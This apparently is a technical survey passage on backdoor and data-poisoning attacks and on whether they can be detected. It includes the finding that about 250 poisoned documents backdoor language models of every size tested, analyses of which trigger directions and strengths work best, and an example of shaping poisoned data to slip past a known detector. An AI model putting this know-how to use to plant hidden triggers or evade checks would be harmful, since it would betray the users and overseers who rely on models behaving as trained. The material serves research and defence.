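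Real networks show some of this. When Li and Liu poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with the BadNets trigger, the network's loss on poisoned images fell faster than its loss on clean ones during the first five passes through the data.

Their condition fixes a share of the training set, however. For a given K and v, doubling n doubles the number of poisoned images required. Their own experiment on MNIST came out differently:

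| Training images | Lowest tested poisoning fraction with success above 95% | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | None up to 10% | 200 were not enough |
| 4,000 | 4% | 160 |
| 6,000 | 3% | 180 |
| 8,000 | 2% | 160 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 |

Li and Liu take the falling fraction as support for their condition. A simpler reading of the counts is that 160 to 200 poisoned images were enough for any training set of 4,000 or more. With 120 poisoned images, success was 85.8% for 4,000 training images and 84.3% for 6,000. The smallest training set is an exception, with only 69% success at 200 poisoned images. The theorem doesn't explain these results, but they don't contradict it, because it gives a sufficient condition and not a necessary one.

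### When the labels are correct

Clean-label poisoning makes a backdoor harder to learn. A cat with a trigger pasted on is still labelled "cat", so the network can fit it by recognizing the cat and ignoring the trigger. No training example shows the trigger on another kind of animal. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, asked when the attack still works.

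They first bound the damage to clean accuracy. Let α be the share of the target class that the attacker has altered, and N the number of training examples. With high probability,

clean error ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) × training error on the poisoned set + a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

The multiplier is 4 with no poisoning, about 4.2 if α is 10%, and 6 if α is 50%. So a network of fixed size that fits a large poisoned training set well will also do well on clean inputs, whatever the trigger looks like. But the guarantee is loose. With 10% of the class poisoned and a training error of 5%, it only bounds clean error at about 21% plus the last term.

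A similar bound for triggered inputs requires the trigger to meet three conditions:

- It hides the target class from a network trained on clean data. The poisoned network then can't fit the altered cats just by recognizing cats.
- It looks similar on images of every class.
- Poisoning changes the network's output for the trigger alone by about as much as it does for an image with the trigger added. Yu and colleagues show that this can hold when the trigger is a "shortcut", a pattern so simple that a linear classifier can separate the altered images from the unaltered ones.

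They tested the conditions on CIFAR-10 by altering 1% of the training images, which is 10% of the target class, and changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range. Noise designed to hide the class succeeded on 22% of triggered images, a shortcut succeeded on 30%, and a trigger that combined the two succeeded on 93%. A single random noise pattern, the same on every image, succeeded on 12%, but this rose to 99% when they doubled the limit on pixel changes. By their measurements, the stronger pattern both hid the class and served as a shortcut.

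That is decent evidence that the conditions matter, and it came from predicting which triggers would work before building one. But the conditions aren't all necessary, since class-hiding noise alone reached about 80% success with the doubled limit, even though it differed a lot from image to image. The theory also assumes ordinary training, and the attack that had succeeded 93% of the time fell to between 12% and 40% against six defences.

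### 250 documents

Until recently, researchers studying attacks on pretraining, the stage when a language model learns from a huge body of text, assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of that text. One 2024 experiment used 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption they are harder to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training sets grew.

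They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then random gibberish. Three runs per setting gave 72 models.

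The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens, about 600 times less than the 0.1% in the earlier experiment.

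Further experiments used other behaviours and other stages of training:

- They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning fractions from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. A similar-looking string rarely set off the switch, so the model had learned roughly the intended condition.
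- They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. GPT-3.5-turbo behaved similarly.

These results rule out a fixed percentage over the range tested, but the "near-constant" number of documents needed could still grow slowly with model size. The experiments show only that this number is between 100 and 250, so it could have grown up to 2.5-fold while the model grew about 22-fold. For example, growth with the fourth root of model size would fit. With 500 documents, the backdoor appeared at about the same stage of training in models of every size, which suggests less growth than that.

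The behaviours were also simple, and more complicated ones may need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples were mixed into the training data.

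### Which theorem predicts a constant number?

Manoj and Blum's comes closest. In their theorem, the attacker needs a number of poisoned examples of the order of

(VC dimension of H + log(1/δ))/ε,

and the size of the clean training set does not appear. They pointed out in 2021 that the poisoned examples can therefore be a vanishingly small share of the data, four years before Souly and colleagues measured this in language models.

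The five-number example shows why. Ordinary inputs have a zero in third place, so only poisoned examples help the learner set the third weight. Suppose the clean data have already fixed the other weights, and the learner picks the smallest third weight that fits the data. After m random poisoned examples, it fails only on triggered inputs more extreme than all m of them, and a new triggered input is that extreme with probability 1/(m + 1). Nineteen poisoned examples therefore give an average success rate of 95%, however much clean data there is.

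But the theorem gets the effect of model size wrong. The number of poisoned examples it gives as sufficient grows with the VC dimension, which for a neural network is at least roughly the number of weights. Going from 600 million to 13 billion parameters should then raise that number about 22-fold, but the measured number hardly changed. Manoj and Blum's bound, like Kaneko's, is also far too loose to forecast with. With ε = 0.05 and constants ignored, it gives 260 billion poisoned examples for the largest model, where 250 were enough.

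The other theorems do worse on this point. Wang and colleagues keep the poisoning fraction fixed. Yu and colleagues' bound for triggered inputs divides by the poisoning fraction α, so it typically becomes useless when the number of poisoned examples stays fixed as the training set grows. Li and Liu's condition would give a constant number of poisoned examples only if the number of features K grew about as fast as the training set.

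Part of Li and Liu's analysis may still help. In their model, the time needed to learn the trigger is proportional to n divided by the number of poisoned images. A language model that reads its data once, in batches of fixed size, also trains for a time proportional to n. The n cancels, so whether the model learns the trigger depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This argument is rough, not a theorem, but it agrees with a conjecture by Souly and colleagues. They found that a model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many of them, and suggested that learning the trigger depends on the number of successive training steps that include poison.

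A better theorem would probably use the complexity of the trigger instead of that of the whole model, as in the calculation with a single free weight. Kaneko's result that installing a trigger by poisoning amounts to learning it also suggests this. If so, a large model needs no more examples than a small one to learn the same string, but a subtle condition should take more examples than a simple one. Souly and colleagues used fixed strings, so their experiments do not test the prediction about subtle conditions.

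The argument for a constant number also depends on the trigger being absent from clean data. Suppose the trigger were a phrase that appears in one clean document in a million. A collection of 250 million clean documents would contain 250 with the phrase, as many as the poisoned ones, and a collection ten times larger would contain 2,500. The attacker would have to add poisoned documents in proportion, so the percentage of poisoned data should matter for common triggers.

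## Which direction and strength make a trigger effective

In Li and Liu's theorem, a longer trigger vector needs fewer poisoned images. They place the trigger at right angles to every useful feature, so their theorem does not distinguish among the many remaining directions. Real data vary much more in some directions than in others, and in the statistical models of Wang et al. and Flynn et al., this variation strongly affects how well a trigger works.

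Both models treat a trigger as a fixed vector that the attacker adds to the input. The vector's direction is the pattern of the change. The trigger's strength is the vector's length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes to each coordinate. The variance in a direction measures how much inputs differ along it. Photographs, for example, vary a lot in overall brightness but very little along a fine checkerboard pattern, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

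### Where clean and triggered inputs overlap

Wang and colleagues start with two classes, labelled 1 and 0. The attacker poisons each training example with probability ρ, adding the trigger η to the input and setting the label to 0, whatever the true class. The learner estimates the probability that an input has label 1. The attacker wants this estimate to be right on clean inputs and zero on triggered ones.

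Let p(x) be the density of clean inputs at x, which measures how common inputs like x are. Triggered inputs are clean inputs moved by η, so their density at x is p(x − η). The poisoned training set mixes the two, and the share of examples at x that are poisoned is

s(x) = ρ p(x − η) / [(1 − ρ) p(x) + ρ p(x − η)].

All of these have label 0. The best estimate anyone could make from the poisoned data is therefore

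(1 − s(x)) × (true probability of label 1 at x).

A good trigger moves inputs to places where clean inputs hardly ever occur, because the attacker needs s to be close to 0 wherever clean inputs are found and close to 1 wherever triggered inputs are found. Suppose ρ = 0.2. If clean and triggered inputs are equally common at x, then s is 0.2, and a true probability of 0.9 is estimated as 0.72. If triggered inputs are a thousand times rarer than clean ones at x, the estimate is 0.8998. If clean inputs are a thousand times rarer than triggered ones, the estimate is at most 0.004.

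The same seven researchers had already argued for this in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* (Xian et al., 2023). As Wang and colleagues summarize it, the hypothesis is that a good attack should not change the model's predictions much, and it led the group to suggest that triggered data should lie far from clean data in terms of probability. The earlier work did not quantify how effective a given attack would be, which the later bounds are meant to do.

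### From overlap to error

A real learner has limited data, so it estimates the poisoned distribution imperfectly, with an average error R. The overlap would make even a perfect estimate differ from what the attacker wants.

To bound the overlap, Wang and colleagues look only at positions along the trigger's direction and make a cut half a trigger length away from the average of class 1. Clean inputs rarely lie beyond the cut, and triggered inputs rarely fall short of it. The averages of the two classes may themselves differ along this direction, by up to a quarter of the trigger's length, and this uses up part of the room. What matters in the end is T, the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its own class average, taken for whichever class has the larger value. For squared error, the bounds are

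clean error ≤ (R + C·T)/(1 − ρ)

triggered error ≤ (R + C·T)/ρ,

where C is a constant. The divisors are there because R is an average over the whole mixture, and in the worst case all of the error falls on one part of it. With ρ = 1%, the bound for triggered inputs is 99 times the bound for clean ones. A small poisoning fraction therefore protects clean accuracy but makes the backdoor less reliable.

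The lower bounds use a related quantity, G. Go one trigger length from the average of class 1, against the trigger's direction, and G is the lowest density of class 1 inputs in a small region around that point. For squared error,

clean error ≥ C₁(ρG)² − C₂√R

triggered error ≥ C₁((1 − ρ)G)² − C₂√R,

with constants that depend on the clean data. As the training set grows, R typically goes to zero but G stays the same. More data can't remove this error, because the learner is then reproducing contaminated data accurately.

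These bounds are useful for comparing triggers, but they are too loose to predict whether one will succeed. For example, with a variance of ½ along the trigger's direction, a trigger of length 5 and ρ = 0.2, T is about 0.077 and C can be taken as 2. The upper bound on triggered error is then 0.77 plus 5R, which is well above the squared error of 0.25 that a model would get by answering "0.5" to every triggered input.

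### The direction of least variance

For Gaussian data, T depends on the trigger's length divided by the standard deviation in its direction. At a given length, T is smallest in the direction where the data vary least, which is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ with the smallest eigenvalue. Wang and colleagues state that this choice minimizes both errors, but their proof shows only that it minimizes the bounds on them. The proof also mistakenly has the attacker minimize ηᵀΣ⁻¹η, which the direction of least variance maximizes, but the conclusion still holds.

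The required length follows from their definition of success: as the training set grows, both errors must shrink at least as fast as the error of a model trained on clean data. Suppose that error shrinks like n^(−γ), where n is the number of training examples. A Gaussian tail beyond a quarter of the trigger's length falls roughly like exp(−‖η‖²/(32σ)), where σ is the variance in the trigger's direction. For the tail to shrink as fast as n^(−γ), it is enough that

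‖η‖² ≥ 32σγ ln n.

Below some smaller multiple of ln n, the attack fails. The two constants in the proof differ by a factor of at least 16, so the theorem gives a growth rate but no usable threshold. Going from 10,000 to a million examples raises ln n from 9.2 to 13.8, so the trigger has to be only about 22% longer.

More data requires a longer trigger because the definition of success is strict. A clean model keeps improving with more data, while the damage from a fixed overlap stays constant, so an attack that always fails on 0.1% of triggered inputs eventually counts as unsuccessful. An attacker satisfied with a 95% success rate has no reason to lengthen the trigger.

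If clean inputs don't vary at all in some direction, T is exactly zero and a trigger of any positive length along it succeeds. Such unused directions also give a linear classifier its spare capacity in Manoj and Blum's framework. Wang and colleagues offer this result as an explanation of triggers that people can't see, since high-dimensional data often occupy only a small part of the available space.

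However, the theorem requires clean inputs to have exactly the same value in the unused direction, and real data usually vary a little in every direction. The theorem also describes what happens as the training set grows without limit. With limited data, a learner that averages over neighbouring examples will blend clean and triggered inputs if the trigger is shorter than its averaging distance.

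### Do experiments agree?

Wang and colleagues first simulated two Gaussian classes in the plane, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a variance of 3 horizontally and ½ vertically. They used 100 training examples, a poisoning fraction of 0.2, and triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles to the line joining the class centres (0°, 45°, 90°, 135° and 180°). The learner was kernel smoothing, which predicts a label by averaging the labels of nearby examples. They ran each experiment 20 times.

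Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered inputs. The triggered error depended strongly on the angle and was lowest at 90°, the direction of least variance. The clean error varied little with the angle, though it was higher at small angles.

This fits the theory, but the design can't show that low variance is the reason, because the vertical direction is also the only one of the five that moves inputs neither towards nor away from the other class. At 0°, the upper bound doesn't apply, since it would require a trigger of length at least 24.

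Wang and colleagues ran a test on images using a BadNets patch in the lower right corner, 2 by 2 pixels on MNIST and 3 by 3 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the data poisoned. They varied the patch's pixel value from 0 to 255. The results for ResNet were as follows.

| Pixel value of the patch | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean accuracy | 82% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST, attack success rate | 72% | 91% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
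| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 82% | 81% | 87% | 90% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, attack success rate | 51% | 62% | 80% | 87% | 99% |

The MNIST results support the claim that longer triggers work better, but they also show how far the "any positive length" theorem is from practice. The corner of a digit image is always dark, so with unlimited data even a pixel value of 1 should work perfectly. In the experiment, that value gave a 72% success rate, and clean accuracy was 17 points lower than with the brightest patch.

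The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret because, according to the paper, the patch replaces the original pixels. The corner of a photograph is usually not black, so replacing it with a value of 1 will often change the image more than replacing it with a value of 30. The pixel value therefore does not measure the length of the change, and the upward trend in the table needs another explanation.

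To check the role of direction, Wang and colleagues also measured how much four attacks on CIFAR-10 changed each dimension of the data, divided by that dimension's standard deviation. The attacks were BadNets, WaNet and two designed to keep poisoned examples from standing out in a model's internal representations. All except BadNets produced larger relative changes in dimensions with low variance, which Wang and colleagues count as support for the theory.

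This is weak evidence. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the same absolute change look larger where the variance is low. A change of 1 counts as 2 if the standard deviation is 0.5, but as 0.5 if it is 2. The comparison also doesn't relate these changes to attack success rates, and BadNets is very successful despite being the exception.

The paper extends the degenerate case, in which the trigger lies in a direction that clean inputs never use, to generative models. Inserting the word "Brunson" made a translation model output the attacker's chosen word in over 96% of cases, while a standard score of translation quality fell by only 0.3%. This result is consistent with the theorem, but it isn't a demanding test because rare words were already known to work well as triggers.

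### When a stronger training trigger backfires

The attacker in this model uses the same trigger in training and at test time, but in practice the two can differ. Someone who wants to fool a self-driving car with a sticker on a stop sign can't make the real sticker too conspicuous, but can make it as bold as they like in the poisoned training images. Flynn and colleagues therefore hold the test trigger fixed and vary only the strength of the training trigger.

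The clean data form two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance matrix, centred at μ for class +1 and at −μ for class −1. The attacker poisons a fraction φ of the whole training set by taking examples from class −1, adding αv to each and relabelling them +1. Here the unit vector v is the trigger direction and α is the training strength. The learner is a linear classifier with weights θ that outputs the sign of the score θᵀx for an input x. Training minimizes the average loss plus a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions and the number of examples grow together, so data never become plentiful relative to the dimension.

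Two numbers describe the trained classifier. The class alignment μᵀθ is the average score of a clean input from class +1. The trigger alignment vᵀθ is the amount by which one unit of trigger raises the score. For a test trigger of strength α_test on an input from class −1,

attack success rate = Φ((α_test · vᵀθ − μᵀθ)/σ),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the scores and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

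Flynn and colleagues report three results:

- Clean accuracy rises as the training trigger gets stronger.
- The attack success rate peaks at some finite training strength and then falls.
- At a given strength, the most damaging direction is the one in which the data vary least.

For squared loss, closed formulas give the behaviour of both alignments and the best direction. The result about direction is proved only for that loss, but the peak in trigger alignment extends to logistic regression and other common convex losses. For clean accuracy under those other losses, the theorems cover the limit of plentiful data, where the classifier approaches one trained without the poisoned examples as α grows. All of these results assume that the trigger is nearly at right angles to the difference between the classes, as a random direction in a high-dimensional space would be.

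### Where the peak lies

A very weak training trigger hardly distinguishes the relabelled examples from ordinary members of class −1. The classifier would need a huge weight on the trigger to fit them, so it mostly treats them as noise. With a very strong training trigger, the classifier learns only a small weight. It has to raise the score of a poisoned example from about −1 to about +1, and if the trigger is 20 units long, a weight of about 0.1 per unit is enough. A weaker trigger at test time then barely changes the score.

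For squared loss, the formula for the strength α* at the peak is approximately

α*² = (1 + τg_μμ) / [φ · τg_vv · (1 + (1 − φ)τg_μμ)].

τ depends on the covariance matrix C of the clean data, the strength λ of the penalty on weights and the ratio of dimensions to examples, but not on the trigger. g_vv is vᵀ(λI + τC)⁻¹v and g_μμ is μᵀ(λI + τC)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix. When the penalty is small and the trigger lies along an eigenvector of C, τg_vv is about 1 divided by the variance in the trigger's direction. τg_μμ measures how far apart the classes are compared with the spread of the data.

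A low-variance trigger can have more influence with a weaker training signal. For example, if φ = 0.05 and both τg_μμ and τg_vv are 1, the numerator is 2 and the denominator is 0.05 × 1.95 = 0.0975, so α*² is about 20.5 and the peak is near 4.5. If the trigger direction instead has a quarter of the variance, τg_vv is 4. The peak then falls to about 2.3, and the trigger alignment at the peak doubles from 0.16 to 0.33.

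At high training strengths, adding more poison (increasing φ) can also reduce the trigger alignment. With τg_μμ = τg_vv = 1 and φ = 0.2, this happens once α exceeds about 10.5. The reason is much the same as before. The classifier already fits the poisoned examples with a small weight, and fitting more of them doesn't require a larger one.

Clean accuracy rises for the same reason. Poisoned examples with a weak trigger look like mislabelled members of class −1, so they pull the classifier away from the correct rule. In the example with φ = 0.05, class alignment rises from 0.45 with no trigger to 0.487 with a very strong one.

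Higher alignment improves accuracy only because data are limited. With plentiful data, the spread of the scores grows in proportion to the alignment, so accuracy stays the same. When there are few examples per dimension, the weights also contain random noise that doesn't grow with the alignment, so a larger alignment is easier to distinguish from the noise. For two CIFAR-10 classes, Flynn and colleagues calculate that this noise contributes about 20% of the scores' variance.

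### Tests on photographs

Flynn and colleagues tested these predictions on airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, with about 9,600 training images of 3,072 values each. The trigger brightened a 2-by-2-pixel patch in the top-left corner. They trained with 20 strengths between 0 and 1.5 and tested with a strength of 0.5, which raises each of the patch's 12 colour values by about 37 on the scale from 0 to 255. They averaged the results over 25 runs.

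With logistic regression, clean accuracy rose steadily as training strength increased, while trigger alignment peaked and then declined. ResNet-18 showed the same rise in clean accuracy and a peak in the attack success rate. This is notable because a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, could in principle learn a separate rule for strong triggers and ignore weak ones.

The experiment on direction used 20 eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix as triggers, ranging from very low to very high variance, all with strength 0.5 in both training and testing. ResNet-18 was most vulnerable to the low-variance triggers. This is better evidence than the two-dimensional simulation or the measurements of relative change, because the experiment holds strength fixed, covers many directions and measures attack success directly.

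### Why the two models seem to disagree

Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger trigger makes an attack more successful, while Flynn and colleagues conclude that a larger training trigger can make it less successful. They can both be right because they compare different things. In the bounds by Wang and colleagues, a larger training trigger comes with an equally large test trigger.

The formulas for squared loss show this directly. The table gives the average score of triggered inputs from class −1, again with φ = 0.05 and τg_μμ = τg_vv = 1. A positive score means the classifier outputs the attacker's label.

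| Training strength | Trigger alignment | Average score, test strength fixed at 4.5 | Average score, test strength equal to training strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | −0.14 | −0.38 |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.07 | −0.17 | 0.93 |

With a fixed test trigger, the attack works at a training strength of 4.5 but fails on the average input at 1 and 20. If the test trigger matches the training trigger, the score keeps rising as strength increases. Alignment is still low at strength 20, but the test trigger is strong enough to compensate.

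In the patch experiments by Wang and colleagues, brighter patches generally went with higher clean accuracy, which ranged from 82% to 99% on MNIST. Both theories also give the same explanation for this, that poisoned examples far from clean ones interfere less with learning the ordinary task.

Both analyses favour trigger directions along which clean data vary little, but for different reasons. Wang and colleagues argue that such a trigger moves inputs out of the region that clean data occupy. Flynn and colleagues argue that a classifier can put a large weight on such a direction with little effect on clean inputs' scores, because those inputs hardly vary along it. The agreement makes the result more credible, since the first argument covers any learner that eventually fits its data well and the second covers linear classifiers with limited data.

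### A defender, varying triggers and other measures of size

Neither model includes a defender, so the attacker has no reason to avoid a trigger that is easy to find. A trigger in a low-variance direction can visibly change the data. In the example above, where the direction has a variance of 0.25 and the training strength is 2.3, moving 5% of the examples by 2.3 raises the variance in that direction to about 0.49. A defender who knew the normal variance could notice this, and a stronger training trigger would make it more obvious. The best trigger against a defender who checks the data may therefore be quite different from the best trigger in these theorems.

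Both models also require the change to be the same for every input. Warping an image or pasting a hat onto it changes each input differently, so there is no single direction whose variance an attacker could minimize. Applying the theorems to embeddings doesn't guarantee such a direction either.

Finally, both models measure a trigger's size only by its Euclidean length. The corner patch in the CIFAR-10 test has the same length as a change of about 2 brightness levels to every value in the image, though the two would differ greatly in how noticeable they are to people. Wang and colleagues list other measures of size as future work. The natural measure for a sparse trigger is the number of changed coordinates. Under that measure the best direction can be different, because the eigenvector with the least variance generally involves many pixels, and an attacker who can change only four pixels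 can't use it.

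## When a backdoor can be detected in principle

A defender who knows how clean data vary can notice a strong trigger by looking in the right direction. Pichler and colleagues proved that a defender who knows the clean data perfectly but nothing about the attack can do no better than guess. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) proved that a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives if the hidden behaviour is rare enough.

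### Detection as a hypothesis test

In Pichler and colleagues' model, a coin toss decides whether there is an attack. If there is no attack, all N training examples come independently from the clean distribution P₀. If there is one, each example comes from P₀ with probability 1 − γ and from the attacker's distribution P_b with probability γ, the poisoning fraction. Each example includes its label, so the model covers both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning. A standard algorithm then trains a network on these examples. The detector receives the network and some extra clean examples, and must decide whether there was an attack.

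The detector's risk is the probability that it answers wrongly, so guessing has a risk of ½. Pichler and colleagues say that a detector has error α if its risk is at most α for every pair of P₀ and P_b in some agreed set. Because the bound must hold for every pair, the detector can't be designed around a known P_b, whereas the attacker can study the detector before choosing P_b. False alarms count as much as missed attacks, which is stricter than common practice. The paper observes that almost all researchers test their defences only on backdoored models and never report how often the defences flag clean ones.

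The agreed set has to exclude attacks that hardly change the data. Pichler and colleagues measure the change by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Even a detector that knows both P₀ and P_b has

risk ≥ ½ − ½ × γN × (distance between P₀ and P_b),

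where γN is the expected number of poisoned examples. With 250 of them, a risk of 10% requires a distance of at least 0.0032. Pichler and colleagues therefore allow only attacks at a distance of at least 1 − β, for some small β. This should make detection easy, because some event is then almost certain for a poisoned example and very unlikely for a clean one.

### The attacker's secret list

The event helps with detection only if the defender knows what it is. Suppose an example can take a billion different values, all equally common in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a million of them at random and draws poisoned examples only from that list. The distance is 0.999, and anyone with the list could spot the attack at once.

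A detector without the list can only look for repeated values. Values drawn from a list of a million repeat sooner than values drawn from a billion, but among 100 examples the chance of any repeat is only about 0.5%. If nothing repeats, the poisoned data look exactly like clean data. The detector's risk is therefore at least 49.5%, even if the attacker replaced every example and the detector has the whole training set and an exact description of P₀. A detector that has only the trained network and some clean examples can't do better, because it has less information.

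This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for a likely shared birthday among 365 days. Repeats become likely once the number of examples approaches the square root of the length of the list. Pichler and colleagues' general bound has the same form. Let |X| be the number of values an example can take, which they call the alphabet size, and let L = ln(1/(2α)). A detector with error α needs

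N ≥ −L/2 + √(L²/4 + (β|X| − 1)L).

For a large alphabet, this is roughly √(β|X|L). If the alphabet is infinite, no finite training set is enough and the risk is ½.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so |X| is 256³⁰⁷². With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the bound is more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is only about 60. The size of the trusted clean set doesn't appear in the bound, so collecting more clean data doesn't lower it.

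### Is the secret list an attack?

The proof assumes that clean data are spread evenly over all possible values, so nearly all clean images would look like static. The attack also works with realistic data, so this assumption isn't the main weakness. An attacker could secretly collect a very long list of genuine, correctly labeled photographs and draw only from it.

But a model trained on genuine photographs with correct labels has no backdoor. In the proof, a poisoned training set without repeats has the same distribution as a clean one, so training on it gives no reason to expect hidden behaviour. The definition requires P_b to be far from P₀ but doesn't require it to change what the model does. The theorem shows that no universal test can detect whether someone replaced the data, but the proof leaves open whether one could find every replacement that installs a working trigger.

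The paper does include an attack that changes the model. Two classes form clouds of points in the plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A detector multiplies each point by its label, projects the result onto one fixed direction, and tests whether the projections follow the distribution expected from clean data. The attacker, who knows this direction, shifts points and flips their labels so that the projections keep the same distribution but the classifier's boundary moves. With 150 examples, half of them poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24, so the detector did not flag the data.

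This shows how an attacker can exploit knowledge of a detector, but it is an easy case because the detector tests only one direction. In a perpendicular direction, the poisoned points lie about seven standard deviations from the clean ones, so a test there would catch them.

### What a detector can still do

Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection works if the alphabet is small enough. Their detector counts how often each value occurs and reports an attack if the frequencies are too far from P₀. It achieves error α whenever

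α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/|X|²).

With 16 possible values, 5% poisoning, α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, about 300,000 examples are enough. For Iris at the same settings, about 10¹⁶ are enough, while the other bound requires about 60. The two theorems don't settle whether a number between those two is enough.

Knowing something about the attack helps much more. Suppose the trigger never occurs in clean data and the defender knows what to look for. The defender then errs only if an attacked training set happens to contain no poisoned examples, so the risk is (1 − γ)ᴺ/2. With 1% poisoning and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.002%. Pichler and colleagues conclude that every useful detector needs some knowledge of the attack. Given the gap in the proof, this conclusion is better supported for tampering in general than for working backdoors.

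Defenders often hope that a good supply of clean examples can replace knowledge of the attack. Pichler and colleagues connect this hope to out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs from a different source than the training data, such as an X-ray sent to a classifier of animals. They treat a whole training set as one input and ask whether it came from the clean source. For a given family of attacks, they prove that these statements are equivalent:

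- Out-of-distribution detection is learnable for that family. With enough clean data, a learner gets as close as desired to the best possible detector, and the same amount of data is enough for every attack in the family.
- A detector with the training set and enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows both P₀ and P_b.

With an infinite alphabet, the family of all distant attacks fails this condition, because a detector beats chance if it knows P_b but can't otherwise. Smaller families may satisfy it. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved several impossibility theorems, but noted that some of their conditions may not hold in practice and gave conditions under which learning is possible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that several negative results become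 positive under non-uniform learnability, where the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. This probably helps a defender less than it helps the theory, because a defender who doesn't know which attack they face also doesn't know when they have collected enough data.

The impossibility result extends to a detector that must judge a single input. Suppose 10% of cases are triggered inputs to a backdoored model, and at least 10% are clean inputs to a clean model. A detector that never raises an alarm has a risk of 10%, and with an infinite alphabet, no detector can guarantee a lower risk against every attack.

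### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues study this last task, judging one input when it arrives, as a game with different rules. The attacker doesn't have to poison data and can replace the model with any other function in a class F of functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an honest function f from F.
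2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input from D, or f* with the trigger. The defender must say which.

The defender has white-box access to the function they receive and can run it on random inputs from D. They know ε but are not told what f is. If no function meets the conditions in step 3 for the attacker, the defender wins automatically. The class F is ε-defendable with a given confidence if some method lets the defender win with at least that probability against every attacker.

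ε limits how often ordinary inputs can set off the hidden behaviour, so a small ε means a rare trigger, though not necessarily a sparse one.

The trigger has to be random because f and f* would otherwise be interchangeable. An attacker who chose the trigger could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input where they differ, and call either one the original. The defender could not tell which one had the backdoor.

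The order of moves also matters. The functions that output 1 on exactly one input form a class with VC dimension 1, which is about as simple as a class can be. But if the attacker saw the trigger before choosing f, they could make f output 1 on the trigger and f* output 1 on another random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, they would see a function that outputs 1 at a random place, along with an unrelated random input, so they could only guess and would lose half the time.

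### Retrain, repeat and vote

Write d for the VC dimension of F. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender can guarantee lies between

1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε,

except that it never falls below ½, because the defender can always guess. For growing classes, the confidence approaches 1 if and only if ε becomes small compared with 1/d.

The defence that achieves the lower value works like this:

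- Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the suspect model's own answers.
- Train a new model on them and record its answer to the suspect input.
- Repeat this many times with fresh inputs.
- Flag the suspect input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect model about it.

The new models predict what the honest function f would output. A new model can be wrong for two reasons. Its training inputs may include some on which f* differs from f, so it learns part of the backdoor. With 1/(5ε) inputs, the chance of this is at most 20%. It may also have too few examples to learn f well, which adds an error of at most about d divided by the number of examples. More examples reduce this error but make it more likely that the model learns part of the backdoor, so the sample size has to balance the two.

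Voting protects against contaminated samples. If at most a fifth of the samples are contaminated on average, then over many repetitions it is very unlikely that a quarter or more are. The proof bounds this probability by exp(−r/200) for r repetitions, so about 920 new models bring the bound down to 1%. Voting can't make up for too few examples, since all the new models may then make the same mistake.

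Suppose the VC dimension is one million.

| | ε is one in a billion | ε is one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs used to train each new model | 200 million | 200 |
| Upper limit on a new model's error if its sample is clean | 0.5% | No useful limit |
| Best confidence the defender can guarantee | Between 98.5% and 99.95% | 50%, the same as guessing |

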